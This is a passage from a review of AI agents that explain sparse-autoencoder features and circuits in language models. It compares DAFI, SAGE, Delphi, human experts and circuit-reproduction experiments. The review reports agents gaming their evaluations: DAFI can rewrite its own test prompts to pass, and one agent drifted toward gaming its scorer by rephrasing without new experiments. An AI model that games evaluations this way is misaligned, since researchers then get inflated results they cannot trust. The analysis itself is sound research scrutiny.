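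The measures also have problems. Detection uses only five texts of each kind, so many labels tie at 1.00. The team defines fuzzing as marking one or two random words in an activating text and counting a success if the judge says those words caused the activation, but a judge with a correct label should usually say they didn't.

In one of the paper's case studies, the revisions clearly corrected the original label, which mentioned "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology. All four added that the feature responds to informal French. But the French was visible in the top-activating examples, so reading them more carefully might have been enough to find it. The original label, which serves as the baseline, may also be an older stored one, because the detailed results list it under Neuronpedia's name. The third revision ranked above the baseline even though the texts it predicted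 would activate the feature did so less than the control texts.

FeatureExplainer's loop costs little in absolute terms. On 26 features with GPT-4o mini, it took 13 calls, about 17,000 tokens, three minutes and $0.006 per feature. The one-shot labeler took one call, 727 tokens and seven seconds, so it could have written about 23 labels with the same number of tokens.

### Explaining the effect on the output as well

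DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, explains what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. It runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and revises its explanations for up to ten rounds. The DAFI team tested it on 250 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

To test the input side of an explanation, a language model writes some prompts that fit the explanation and some that fall just outside it. Coverage is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of the other prompts that don't. The Input score is the harmonic mean of the two.

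For the output side, DAFI strengthens the feature in a text where it already fires and records which possible next words become more or less likely. The Output score is

(increases the explanation covers − decreases it covers) / all increases

In an invented example, strengthening a feature raises the scores of "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and "the" by 1, and lowers the score of "fierce" by 2. The explanation "affectionate words" gets 7/8, or 0.88. "Adjectives" gets (7 − 2)/8, or 0.63, because it also covers "fierce", which the feature suppresses. The Functional score comes from a judge model, which rates the connection between the two sides from 1 to 5.

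| System | Features | Input (%) | Output (%) | Functional | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3 | – | – | 0.80M |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8 | – | 0.005M |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4 | 66.7 | 4.0 | 0.76M |
| DAFI, first pass | 250 | 83.3 | 32.5 | 3.0 | – |
| DAFI, after revision | 250 | 93.3 | 69.5 | 4.0 | – |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 3.08M |
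| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 13.30M |

The team emphasises DAFI's leads of 13.1 points over SAGE and 38.9 over Token Change, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' one-pass method based on a feature's effect on the output. Neither lead measures the value of experimenting, because SAGE is itself an agent and DAFI's first pass, which scored 82.1 on the same 100 features, already beat SAGE's finished explanations. Revision then raised DAFI's score by 9.3 points.

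DAFI's first pass is the fairest baseline available because it uses the same backbone, examples and instructions as the final version. It is a little stronger than an ordinary one-shot labeler, since it writes several input explanations and keeps the one whose test sentences activate the feature most reliably. Across all 250 features, revision raised the Input score by 10 points and the Output score by 37 over this baseline.

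The Claude Code results support this reading. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which the team ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same nine-step procedure and passing scores. In the limited version, the token budget was based on DAFI's use. Claude Code could always finish its first round, but that usually left no budget for revision, and its scores nearly match those of DAFI's first pass. Without a limit, Claude Code caught up with DAFI on the Input and Functional scores but not on the Output score, and it used about 17 times as many tokens. Both agents therefore improved by revising, although they could see the scores they had to pass.

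The team also tested DAFI with different starting evidence. Instead of giving it Neuronpedia's examples, they fed the language model almost every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones activated the feature. The first pass then scored 72.7 on the 100 features, 9.4 points lower than with the examples. Revision reduced the gap to 2.9 points, so it can make up for much of a poor start, though good examples still helped.

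### The risk of revising until the test is passed

An agent that revises an explanation until it passes a test will do well on that test even if the explanation has become no more accurate. Suppose that 80% of the sentences an explanation covers activate the feature. On a test with ten such sentences, the explanation has a 38% chance of scoring at least 9. If an agent tries four equally good explanations and keeps the best result, the chance rises to 85%. On fresh sentences, the chosen explanation would still score 8 on average.

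DAFI's scores can rise through luck, but also because it can change its own tests. If coverage is low, its instructions suggest narrowing the explanation and writing new positive prompts. If boundary rejection is low, they suggest naming explicit exclusions and writing new boundary prompts. An explanation can get easy boundary prompts by excluding something the feature does ignore, even if it still leaves out something that activates the feature. If the Output score is low, DAFI can replace the texts in which it measures the effect.

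One of the team's own examples shows that an explanation can score perfectly and still leave out the most common activating word in the corpus examples. In Neuronpedia's 45 examples for the feature, that word was "the". DAFI's scan of the vocabulary also found "inthe" and words for "in the" in several other languages. DAFI's most specific explanation, Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", scored 100% on both coverage and boundary rejection.

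The final scores also bunch just above the passing mark, so they partly reflect where the agent was told to stop. DAFI stops when the Output score reaches 0.5 and the other scores pass too. Lowering the Output mark to 0.4 would have raised the share of features that pass on every score only from 80.0% to 80.8%, while raising the mark to 0.6 would have cut that share to 62.8%.

The DAFI team ran several checks, but most test the judge instead of the explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, agreed with 87.1% of the original pass decisions on the Output score and 80.4% on the Functional score, but it saw the same evidence. Two DAFI authors with sparse autoencoder experience rated 40 finished explanations without seeing the scores. Their ratings of the proposed connection's plausibility correlated with the Functional score at 0.81 and 0.78. They did not compare first-pass explanations with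 revised ones, so their ratings don't show that people would prefer the revisions.

A more independent test used steering, which means strengthening a feature to make a model write about a chosen concept. A judge used DAFI's explanations and scores to pick, from 500 concept-feature pairs, those likely to steer well, and a different model graded the resulting texts. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, the chosen features did 23.2% better than the full set. DAFI's explanations therefore contain information useful outside its loop. Repeating the test with first-pass explanations would show how much of that information came from revising.

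On the input side, SAGE's predictive score is the best answer to the circularity problem, because SAGE never sees the test texts or practises predicting activations word by word. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a gain of similar size, with agents that predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. But the agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built in *automating interpretability with agents 2* only matched Delphi, and they found that their attempts to improve it drifted towards gaming the scorer.

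FeatureExplainer has no comparable test of its revised labels. Its team reports some agreement with human experts, but for a companion tool that searches for features. Given Python code sorted by type of quotation mark, the tool found two of the four neurons that researchers had taken about a day to link to closing quotes by hand. This result supports the statistical search but provides little evidence about the accuracy of the explanations.

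### Which features gain from revision

Revision most clearly improves explanations of output effects, raising the Output score for 69.6% of DAFI's 250 features. For inputs, the lower of the coverage and boundary rejection scores improved for only 35.2% of features and stayed the same for 64.4%. One pass is often enough to explain what activates a feature, but usually not what the feature promotes. The table shows how this varies with depth in the network.

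| Layer | Input score, first pass | Input score, revised | Output score, first pass | Output score, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 96 | 23 | 68 |
| 6 | 82 | 94 | 31 | 71 |
| 12 | 82 | 92 | 28 | 66 |
| 18 | 80 | 91 | 34 | 72 |
| 24 | 79 | 94 | 47 | 70 |

In layer 0, features often respond to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, and there was little left to improve on the input side. SAGE, by contrast, had its largest predictive gain in the earliest layer tested. The difference may come from the one-shot methods. Neuronpedia's labels tended to describe a topic, such as land habitats, when the feature responded to the word "terrestrial". DAFI's first prompt lists the activating words separately from their contexts, which makes this mistake less likely. If the one-shot method does explain the difference, a better prompt could replace many of the experiments on word-level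 features.

Experiments are harder to replace when a feature depends on context. One DAFI feature in layer 18 responded to none of the 255,994 tokens when each appeared alone, so a fixed scan of single tokens would have missed it. When DAFI put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". Such cases may be uncommon, since DAFI needed follow-up scans for only five of the 100 features in this test.

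The evidence on polysemantic features is weaker. Han and colleagues argue that SAGE finds several meanings naturally because it tests several explanations at once, but they don't report separate scores for polysemantic features. In one of their examples, SAGE confirmed that a feature for locks in computer code ignores "He turned the lock on the door". But the one-shot label already mentioned multithreading, so few readers would have expected the feature to fire on that sentence.

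FeatureExplainer did worse on its polysemantic example. The one-shot label mentioned medical research, and another candidate mentioned code and equations. In its revisions, the agent tried to fit everything into one description and ended up with pharmacology, geometry and traces of Spanish grammar. None of the revisions ranked above the one-shot label. But FeatureExplainer flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported the competing explanations, which may be more useful for a polysemantic feature than another revision of a single label.

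### Reading a feature without examples

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a feature's direction into a language model's internal activations and train the later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can then label a new feature from its direction alone, without top-activating examples or experiments. They report that this works on features left out of training and on separately trained autoencoders, and that a small adapter extends it to features from other language models.

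A trained verbalizer is still a one-shot labeler, because it can't test its description or gather more evidence. Its advantage is that it doesn't require searching a large body of text for each new autoencoder. It could also give an agent a first hypothesis to test on new sentences, particularly for features with no known activating examples.

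## What happened when people, an agent and a one-shot labeler explained the same features?

When human experts, an agent and a one-shot labeler explained the same 27 sparse-autoencoder features, the labeler scored highest, the agent slightly lower, and the experts well below both. Parkhamchuk and Payne described this comparison on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. People had done better in earlier comparisons. OpenAI's contractors outscored GPT-4 in 2023, and crowd workers did better with experts' descriptions than with MAIA's. The experts' low scores here probably reflect how a judge model applied their explanations more than how well they understood the features, although some of their explanations may have been wrong.

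### What each explainer had to work with

Parkhamchuk and Payne did the work in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They took features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model that DAFI's team also studied, and used Delphi as the one-shot labeler. Delphi and the agent both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write their explanations, and the same model judged all three sets.

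The agent had tools like those a researcher would use on Neuronpedia. It could read examples from the whole range of activations, including texts that don't activate the feature, and see which next words the feature promotes. It could also steer Gemma by strengthening or weakening the feature. The steering tool chose a strength by measuring how much the change shifted Gemma's next-word probabilities, because steering too strongly produced gibberish.

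Parkhamchuk and Payne found the hypothesis tester most useful. It offered four kinds of test:

- sentences that should activate the feature;
- sentences that should not;
- matched pairs that differ only in the suspected cause;
- edge cases designed to break the current explanation.

In one run, the agent studied a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". It wrote sentences about music videos, predicted that they would not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

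The human experts were mechanistic interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia to test their own prompts and steer the model. The post doesn't state how many took part, how experienced they were or how long they had. They may also have seen different examples than the agent did. Neuronpedia draws its examples from about 4.7 million tokens of text, while the agent and Delphi used examples from 30 million tokens of another collection.

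A bigger difference was that the experts and the agent had different goals. The experts wrote for a reader, following five criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had set: cover most activations, stay within one or two sentences, account for edge cases, give clear boundaries and mention any effect on the output. The agent was also writing for the judge, because it could score its drafts during a run and revise them to raise the score.

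### People came last on all three scores

The table gives average scores in percent. Detection and fuzzing rely on the judge model to apply the explanation as a rule. The embedding score instead converts the explanation and the texts into lists of numbers and checks whether the activating texts are closer to the explanation than the other texts are.

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
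|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The post's summary makes the human result look worse than it was. It compares 58% for people with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is for detection alone, while the other two figures are averages over all three scores. On the same average, people scored 67.6%, 14 points below the agent rather than 24.

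The post gives no error margins. The agent and Delphi won 13 features each, and the agent's 2.2-point deficit against Delphi is too small to show that either was better. The human deficit is too consistent to be luck. If all three explainers were equally likely to win each feature, people would win at most one of the 27 features in only about one in 4,000 such studies.

The embedding scores are the first reason to doubt that the experts misunderstood the features. The experts trailed by 1.6 points on this score, compared with 18 to 27 points on the two scores that use a judge. An expert who had described the wrong subject would usually lose on all three. However, the embedding score penalizes small errors only lightly, because words like "Wednesday" and "Thursday" are close in meaning, so it can't show that the experts set the right boundaries.

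### Three features up close

On feature 1, the experts' explanation was more complete than Delphi's but scored far lower. Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and they scored 59%.

The experts' rule covers every text that Delphi's covers, so a judge that applied it correctly would find at least as many of the activating texts. It could score lower only by wrongly picking texts with "thus far" or "to date". Suppose half the test texts activate the feature and the score is the share of correct answers. For the score to fall from 97.5% to 59%, more than three-quarters of the non-activating texts would have to contain one of those phrases. This is very unlikely, because the feature fires on fewer than one token in a thousand and the phrases are uncommon.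 The judge must have misapplied the rule, probably because of its wording. The experts described which word in a phrase the feature fires on, while Delphi named a phrase to look for.

Independent data from Neuronpedia also suggests that the experts were right about the extra phrase. The next words that feature 1 promotes most strongly are "date" and "far", as expected if the feature fires on the "to" of "to date" and the "so" of "so far". The post doesn't name the exact version of the autoencoder, but Neuronpedia's pages for a version of the same size from the same layer fit the post's descriptions, so they very likely show the same features.

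Feature 11 is a different case because the experts described its effect on the output, while Delphi described a pattern in the input. The experts wrote that the feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications", which scored 55% on detection. Delphi's explanation scored 85.5%. Neuronpedia lists "applications" and "uses" as the words the feature promotes most, so the experts described its effect correctly. But EleutherAI treats an explanation as "a classifier" of texts, so a correct description of the output improves the detection score only if it also helps the judge recognise the input.

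Feature 7's scores are harder to interpret. The experts explained the feature as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and their explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that both scores are below chance, which is about 50%, and say that the explanation proved accurate in manual testing. The judge often picked the wrong texts, perhaps because its idea of "nonstandard" differed from the experts'. But the explanation may also have been wrong about texts the experts didn't try, since people testing by hand can miss counterexamples, as agents can.

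The agent had trouble with feature 7 too. It tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times without running another experiment, gaining two percentage points. Its final explanation scored 73.1% on embedding, well below the agent's average of 87.5%.

### Did people explain worse, or did the judge?

Feature 1 supports the view that the judge used the experts' explanations badly, and feature 11 shows that the score did not reflect part of what the experts had found. Neither case suggests that people understood the feature less well. But Parkhamchuk and Payne chose these cases to illustrate their criticism of the scores, so we also need evidence from the other features.

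They sorted all 27 features by how much of the total activation came from the single most common token, so a feature that fires almost entirely on one word has a high share. The table gives the average of the three scores for each group. "Best of three" takes the highest-scoring explanation for each feature, and the last column is the difference between that and the human score.

| Share from the most common token | Features | People | Agent | Delphi | Best of three | People's shortfall |
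|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 21.6 |
| 20–50% | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 19.1 |
| 10–20% | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 12.0 |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 17.2 |

People fell furthest behind, by 21.6 points, on features where one word accounts for at least half of the activation. These should be the easiest features to explain, because an expert looking at a page of examples would almost certainly notice the word. Poor understanding is therefore an unlikely cause, but the gap would make sense if the experts added qualifications that the judge handled badly. The group has only five features, so one or two very low scores could also account for much of the gap.

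Explanations seem to score better when they name something easy to spot in a text, whether a list of words or a short phrase such as "so far". Explanations that require judgement, such as deciding whether a word is being used in a nonstandard way, score badly even if they are right. Length alone doesn't explain the scores. The experts' explanation of feature 1 was longer than Delphi's, while on feature 44 they used 14 words and Delphi used 89.

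Parkhamchuk and Payne offer a related explanation. Top-activating examples often look clean, but they say that more than 98% of activations are weaker, noisier and look different. Experts who looked at the weaker activations qualified their explanations to cover them, and the judge then struggled to apply the longer rules. Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that these explanations are more accurate is plausible, but it rests on their own five criteria, and the post reports no blind comparison.

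Two inexpensive tests could show how much of the deficit comes from the judge. One is to reword the experts' explanations as plain instructions, without changing their content, and score them again. Feature 1, for example, would become "texts containing 'so far', 'thus far' or 'to date'". The other is to have people do the detection task, much as crowd workers did in MAIA's photograph test. If the experts' explanations of language-model features still scored low with both changes, the explanations were probably worse.

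### Is there a ceiling on the scores?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many features have no clean one-sentence explanation, and that this limits how well any explanation can score. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or a feature may fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead. Since even experts couldn't beat the automated methods, they see weak evidence that the features themselves are the limiting factor.

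The human scores are poor evidence that all three methods were near a ceiling, because people scored 12 to 22 points below the best score in every group. The agent and Delphi weren't at a ceiling either. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that a simple script outperformed both by trying several explanation strategies and keeping whichever scored highest, without any further investigation of the features.

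Other results do suggest that some features are harder to explain than others. The best score falls from 91.6% in the most concentrated group to 76.7% in the least concentrated. The agent's and Delphi's scores are also correlated across features (0.81). Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as a sign that the two converged on the same style of explanation, but it would also happen if some features were easier for everyone to explain. They cite *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) as evidence that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, meaning they often fail to fire on texts similar to the ones that activate them. Any short explanation of such a feature will look too broad.

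However, a low score can come from a feature that is hard to explain or from an explanation that is hard for a judge to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne compare two similarly broad explanations. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection, and "function words in narrative text" scored 39%. They attribute the gap to the features. But a judge can easily check for the name of a month, whereas almost every English sentence contains function words such as "the" and "of", so the second explanation does little to help the judge pick out the texts that activate the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues more generally that scoring a written explanation mixes up the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature, and proposes measures that need no explanation.

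*Multi-shot AutoInterp* offers the opposite hypothesis, that some features seem uninterpretable only because earlier studies tried to explain them in a single shot. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent interacted with its features and gained nothing on average. But it spent much of its effort rewording its explanations, so the result is little evidence of what an agent could gain from more experiments.

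### What was wrong with Delphi's explanations

Before building the agent, Parkhamchuk and Payne had checked Delphi's explanations of the autoencoder's first 50 features against their five criteria. They judged that 19 of them, or 38%, failed:

| Fault | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Missed that the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Difficult to read or too long | 3 |
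| Factually wrong | 2 |

Only two explanations were factually wrong, so the 38% is not an error rate in the ordinary sense. In one of the two, Delphi described feature 36 as detecting short substrings, but the feature fires on tokens ending in "u".

Delphi could hardly have avoided the seven output faults, because it doesn't use the words a feature promotes. EleutherAI has suggested using these words to sharpen explanations, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave them to a one-shot labeler, so fixing these faults doesn't require an agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne call the automated explanations of such features wrong, but Delphi's explanation of feature 11 identified activating texts well enough to score 85.5%. It was incomplete because it covered only the input side, and explanations of one side will be incomplete for many features. *From Input to Output* found that 70.7% of the features DAFI could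 interpret reliably on both sides had different input and output meanings.

The scores don't reflect that three of the explanations are unreadable. For feature 44, Delphi wrote an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges, while the experts described temporal information in formal event announcements. Neuronpedia gives a similar label to the experts', "information about public events and their details". A judge model can process an 89-word list, but a researcher scanning hundreds of labels would much prefer the short version.

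### Did the agent fix these faults?

In runs on features where Delphi had failed, the agent produced some better explanations. On feature 20, it dropped Delphi's long lists of tokens and found a pattern of paragraph breaks that Delphi had missed. On feature 6, Delphi had said the feature responds to the preposition "on", while the agent said it responds to nouns related to television. Neuronpedia's data also point to television, since the word the feature promotes most is "show". But one of Neuronpedia's labels is "before names of television shows", and "on" often comes just before the name of a show. Delphi may have named a word that does activate the feature but left out the context in which it does.

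An error like the one on feature 6 should also lower a detection score, because "on" appears in all sorts of texts. The agent's clearest improvement that the scores don't capture is readability, since Parkhamchuk and Payne found its explanations generally shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. When the agent was wrong, it tended to be too specific, while Delphi tended to be vague but roughly right.

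The agent did little about the output faults, although it had the tools. It rarely steered the model, because describing a feature's effect on the output doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions over several versions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, which the scores favored. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Delphi, also proposes intervention scoring, which rates how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are and accounts for features that other methods miss. The three-way comparison didn't include this score, which could have encouraged the agent to explain effects on the output.

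Some of the agent's failures were unrelated to the scores. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation partway through but kept revising and finished with a worse one. A run used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and by the end the agent often neglected its early findings. It consistently did better with a tool that let it save observations and reread them before writing the final explanation. It also tended to keep refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started over.

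We can't tell how many of Delphi's 19 faults the agent would have fixed, because the post gives only a few examples and reports no second round of grading against the five criteria. Grading the agent's explanations of the same 50 features, without telling the graders who wrote which, would answer the question more directly than detection or fuzzing. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, using the agent to explain all 16,384 features in this autoencoder would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000, so the benefit would have to be large to justify using it on every feature.

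The project's mentor, Georg Lange, has since turned to agents that trace whole circuits. In the 2026 project *Agentic Mechanistic Interpretability*, he plans to have agents test hypotheses about features and circuits by intervening in the model, and to use the results to improve the features themselves. If poor features are what limits the explanations, this could help more than relabeling them again.

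## Can agents reproduce the circuit explanations that experts published?

On six circuits that experts had already explained, Haklay and colleagues (BlackboxNLP 2026) found that an agent matched the published explanations about as closely as a one-shot labeler running on the same model did. This result is hard to interpret because some of the published explanations are inaccurate and the model had memorised at least one of them. On a different test, which needs no published answer, both systems scored well below the experts on average.

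### Six circuits and their published parts

For each of the six tasks, the table shows the number of components in the published circuit and the number of groups the experts sorted them into.

| Task | Model | Example and correct answer | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" → Mary | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | the same kind of sentence | 14 | 7 |
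| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → any number above 32 | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → O | 8 | 3 |
| Colored objects | GPT-2 XL | a list of colored objects, then a question about the pencil → blue | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | a list of boxes and their contents, then "Box F contains the" → apple | 61 | 4 |

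Nearly all the components are attention heads, which researchers name by layer and number, so head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is the best known. Its early heads detect that "John" appears twice. Heads in the middle layers, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Those later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence. Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the model's confidence in the name they attend to.

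Haklay and colleagues told both systems which component to explain and at which position in the text to study it. The original researchers had to find the important components first, which is a large part of explaining a circuit. The comparison therefore covers only the later work of explaining components already known to matter.

### How the agent studied a head

Both systems ran on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had three main tools:

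- An attention pattern shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier token.
- The logit lens converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next word, as if the rest of the network did nothing.
- Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from a different prompt and measures how the model's predictions change.

The first two only observe the component. Patching is an intervention, so it can show whether the model depends on the component, and the agent's instructions required it. After each batch of results, the agent had to write two to five hypotheses and design experiments to tell them apart, using both new prompts and the ones it was given.

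In a published session on head 9.9, a name mover, the agent started with attention patterns and logit-lens results. The head gave 0.81 to 0.87 of its attention to the recipient's name in the first three sentences, and the logit lens often assigned that name a probability above 0.9. The agent proposed that the head might find recipients in sentences about giving, find whichever person isn't acting, or attend to names early in the sentence. It then tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head.

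The agent concluded that the head identifies the person who is not acting and makes that person's name more likely after "to". Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent also reported that the head doesn't respond this way to companies or celestial bodies, and claimed, without testing this, that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense".

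The agent's explanation agrees with the published account on the main point, but it credits head 9.9 with work that other heads do. In the published circuit, the S-inhibition heads determine which name the name mover should avoid, and the name mover copies the name it attends to as a result. The agent studied one component at a time, and none of its tools measured how one head changes another head's attention. It could therefore see that head 9.9 attends to the correct name, but not that other heads cause this. A human expert would usually patch one head and observe the effect on the next, so some of the difference between the agent's explanation and the experts' may come from the agent's tools.

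### More than 14 tool calls, and a tie

The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component, or about 2,000 calls for one pass over all 140 components. The one-shot labeler received a fixed batch of experimental results. A judge model, GPT-5, then compared the explanations with the published ones. The scores include component functionality accuracy, which measures whether the description of a component matches its published function, and component assignment accuracy, which measures whether a system sorts the components into the same groups as the experts.

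The agent's explanations were close enough to the published ones to seem competitive with those of human experts, but so were the one-shot labeler's. The starting evidence probably explains much of this tie. In the session on head 9.9, the first results already showed that the head attends to the recipient and promotes that name. That is nearly the whole published description, and a labeler can write it without running any experiments. Similarly, in FIND, GPT-4 gained almost nothing from experiments on single concepts when it started with ten good examples.

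Haklay and colleagues argue that the agent still has an advantage the score can't measure. The agent tested whether its hypotheses held for new kinds of sentences, while the labeler had no way to revise its first guess. If head 9.9 does ignore companies, the agent learned something about it that the labeler could not have. But the published description doesn't mention companies, so the finding doesn't raise the agent's score, and a judge might even count it as a mismatch.

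### Errors and overlaps in the published explanations

Some apparent mistakes by the two systems were faults in the published explanations. For example, the literature describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

Entity tracking has a larger problem of the same kind. The experts labelled 40 heads as value fetchers, which should attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the text. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, measuring how often each head attended most to the correct object, how often the logit lens ranked one of the wrong objects first, and how often patching the head made the correct answer more likely. The table shows the results for four of the heads.

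| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Puts a wrong object first | Patching raises the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Heads 18.3 and 15.5 fit the label well, but head 24.5 promotes a wrong object in two-thirds of the examples, and head 14.13 almost never attends to the correct one.

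The published circuit could still be right, because the experts described the group as a whole, and 40 heads can jointly fetch the right object even if many of them are unreliable. But GPT-5 had to judge each head separately. An agent that correctly reported that head 24.5 favors wrong objects would disagree with the answer key, while a labeler could match the key on all 40 heads by guessing "copies the object from the right box" every time.

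The published groups in this circuit also overlap. Head 11.23 belongs to three of the four groups, and head 12.23 to two. The systems had to put every component into a cluster, and a system that gives each head only one role can't reproduce this grouping exactly. The boundary between two roles can also be a matter of judgement. A low score might therefore mean that the system was wrong, that the experts were wrong, or that both grouped the heads in reasonable but different ways.

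### What Claude already knew

Haklay and colleagues checked whether Claude already knew the published circuits by asking it to describe the indirect-object circuit without experiments or web access. In the reply they print, Claude gave the published roles of 16 of the 18 heads, leaving out the two negative name movers. It also added two heads to the wrong group.

GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory, with some details wrong. This could distort the scores in a different way, because a judge that can recall the function of head 9.9 may mark a vague description of it as correct.

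The memorisation would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, though the one-shot labeler's explanation of head 9.9 used the phrase "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on the circuit, even though Claude could recite most of it when asked. Mistakes and different wording from the paper's are poor evidence that a model worked something out for itself.

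Entity tracking shows that a model can also guess an explanation well. Claude said in every run that it didn't recognise this circuit, and it couldn't list the heads. It still suggested, broadly in line with what the experts had found, that early heads tie each object to its box, middle heads carry this information forward, and later heads look up the requested box and copy its contents. The task can be done in only a few sensible ways, and someone who has read about other circuits can probably name the main steps without looking inside the model.

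Both systems could use the same memory, so it gave neither an unfair advantage. But it may have hidden a real difference between them, because 14 more tool calls can add little if Claude has already memorized that head 9.9 copies the recipient's name.

### Adding noise to the results

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They shuffled each result at random and blended the shuffled version with the original:

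noisy result = (1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

The researchers tried seven levels of α, where 0 leaves the results intact and 1 scrambles them completely, with three random seeds per level. A system that recites the answer from memory should do about equally well at every level, while one that depends on the evidence should get worse as α increases.

Both systems' accuracy dropped little up to α = 0.7, then fell sharply. The fall shows that they were using the results, because their accuracy would have held if they had relied on memory alone. Their accuracy at α = 0.7 is harder to explain, because most of each result was noise at that level.

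The agents may have remembered the answer, but they may also have identified it despite the noise. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. Shuffling moves the 0.9 to a random entry in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At α = 0.7, the random token has a probability of 0.63 and "Mary" still has 0.27. If the random token is a fragment of an unrelated word, a careful reader will ignore it and notice the name in second place. The reader will also see that the random token changes from prompt to prompt while the recipient's name keeps appearing.

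The sharp fall doesn't rule out a contribution from memory either. A model that has memorised the right answer may still give a different one when every result contradicts it. With intact results, the same model could recognise the circuit and give the memorised answer, which the evidence would support. A cleaner test would use planted circuits that no paper has described.

### Swapping heads to check the groups

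Haklay and colleagues also developed a check that does not need expert explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

An attention head has two parts that can be swapped separately. Its KQ circuit determines where it attends, and its OV circuit determines what information it passes on. For every pair of heads, the researchers swapped one part at a time and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities on 40 examples. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two changes:

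dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are identical. Swapping both parts matters for heads such as the name movers and the negative name movers. Both kinds attend to the same names, so exchanging their KQ circuits should change little, but exchanging their OV circuits should change a lot because name movers promote the name and negative name movers suppress it.

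The silhouette score then measures how well each head fits its group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Suppose a name mover has an average distance of 0.10 to the other name movers and 0.25 to the S-inhibition heads, the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.25 = 0.60. If a system mistakenly puts it among the S-inhibition heads, a and b swap values and the silhouette becomes −0.60. A grouping's score is the average silhouette of its heads.

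The table shows the average scores for each task and the best single run of each system. The random groupings have the same group sizes as the systems' groupings.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
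| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
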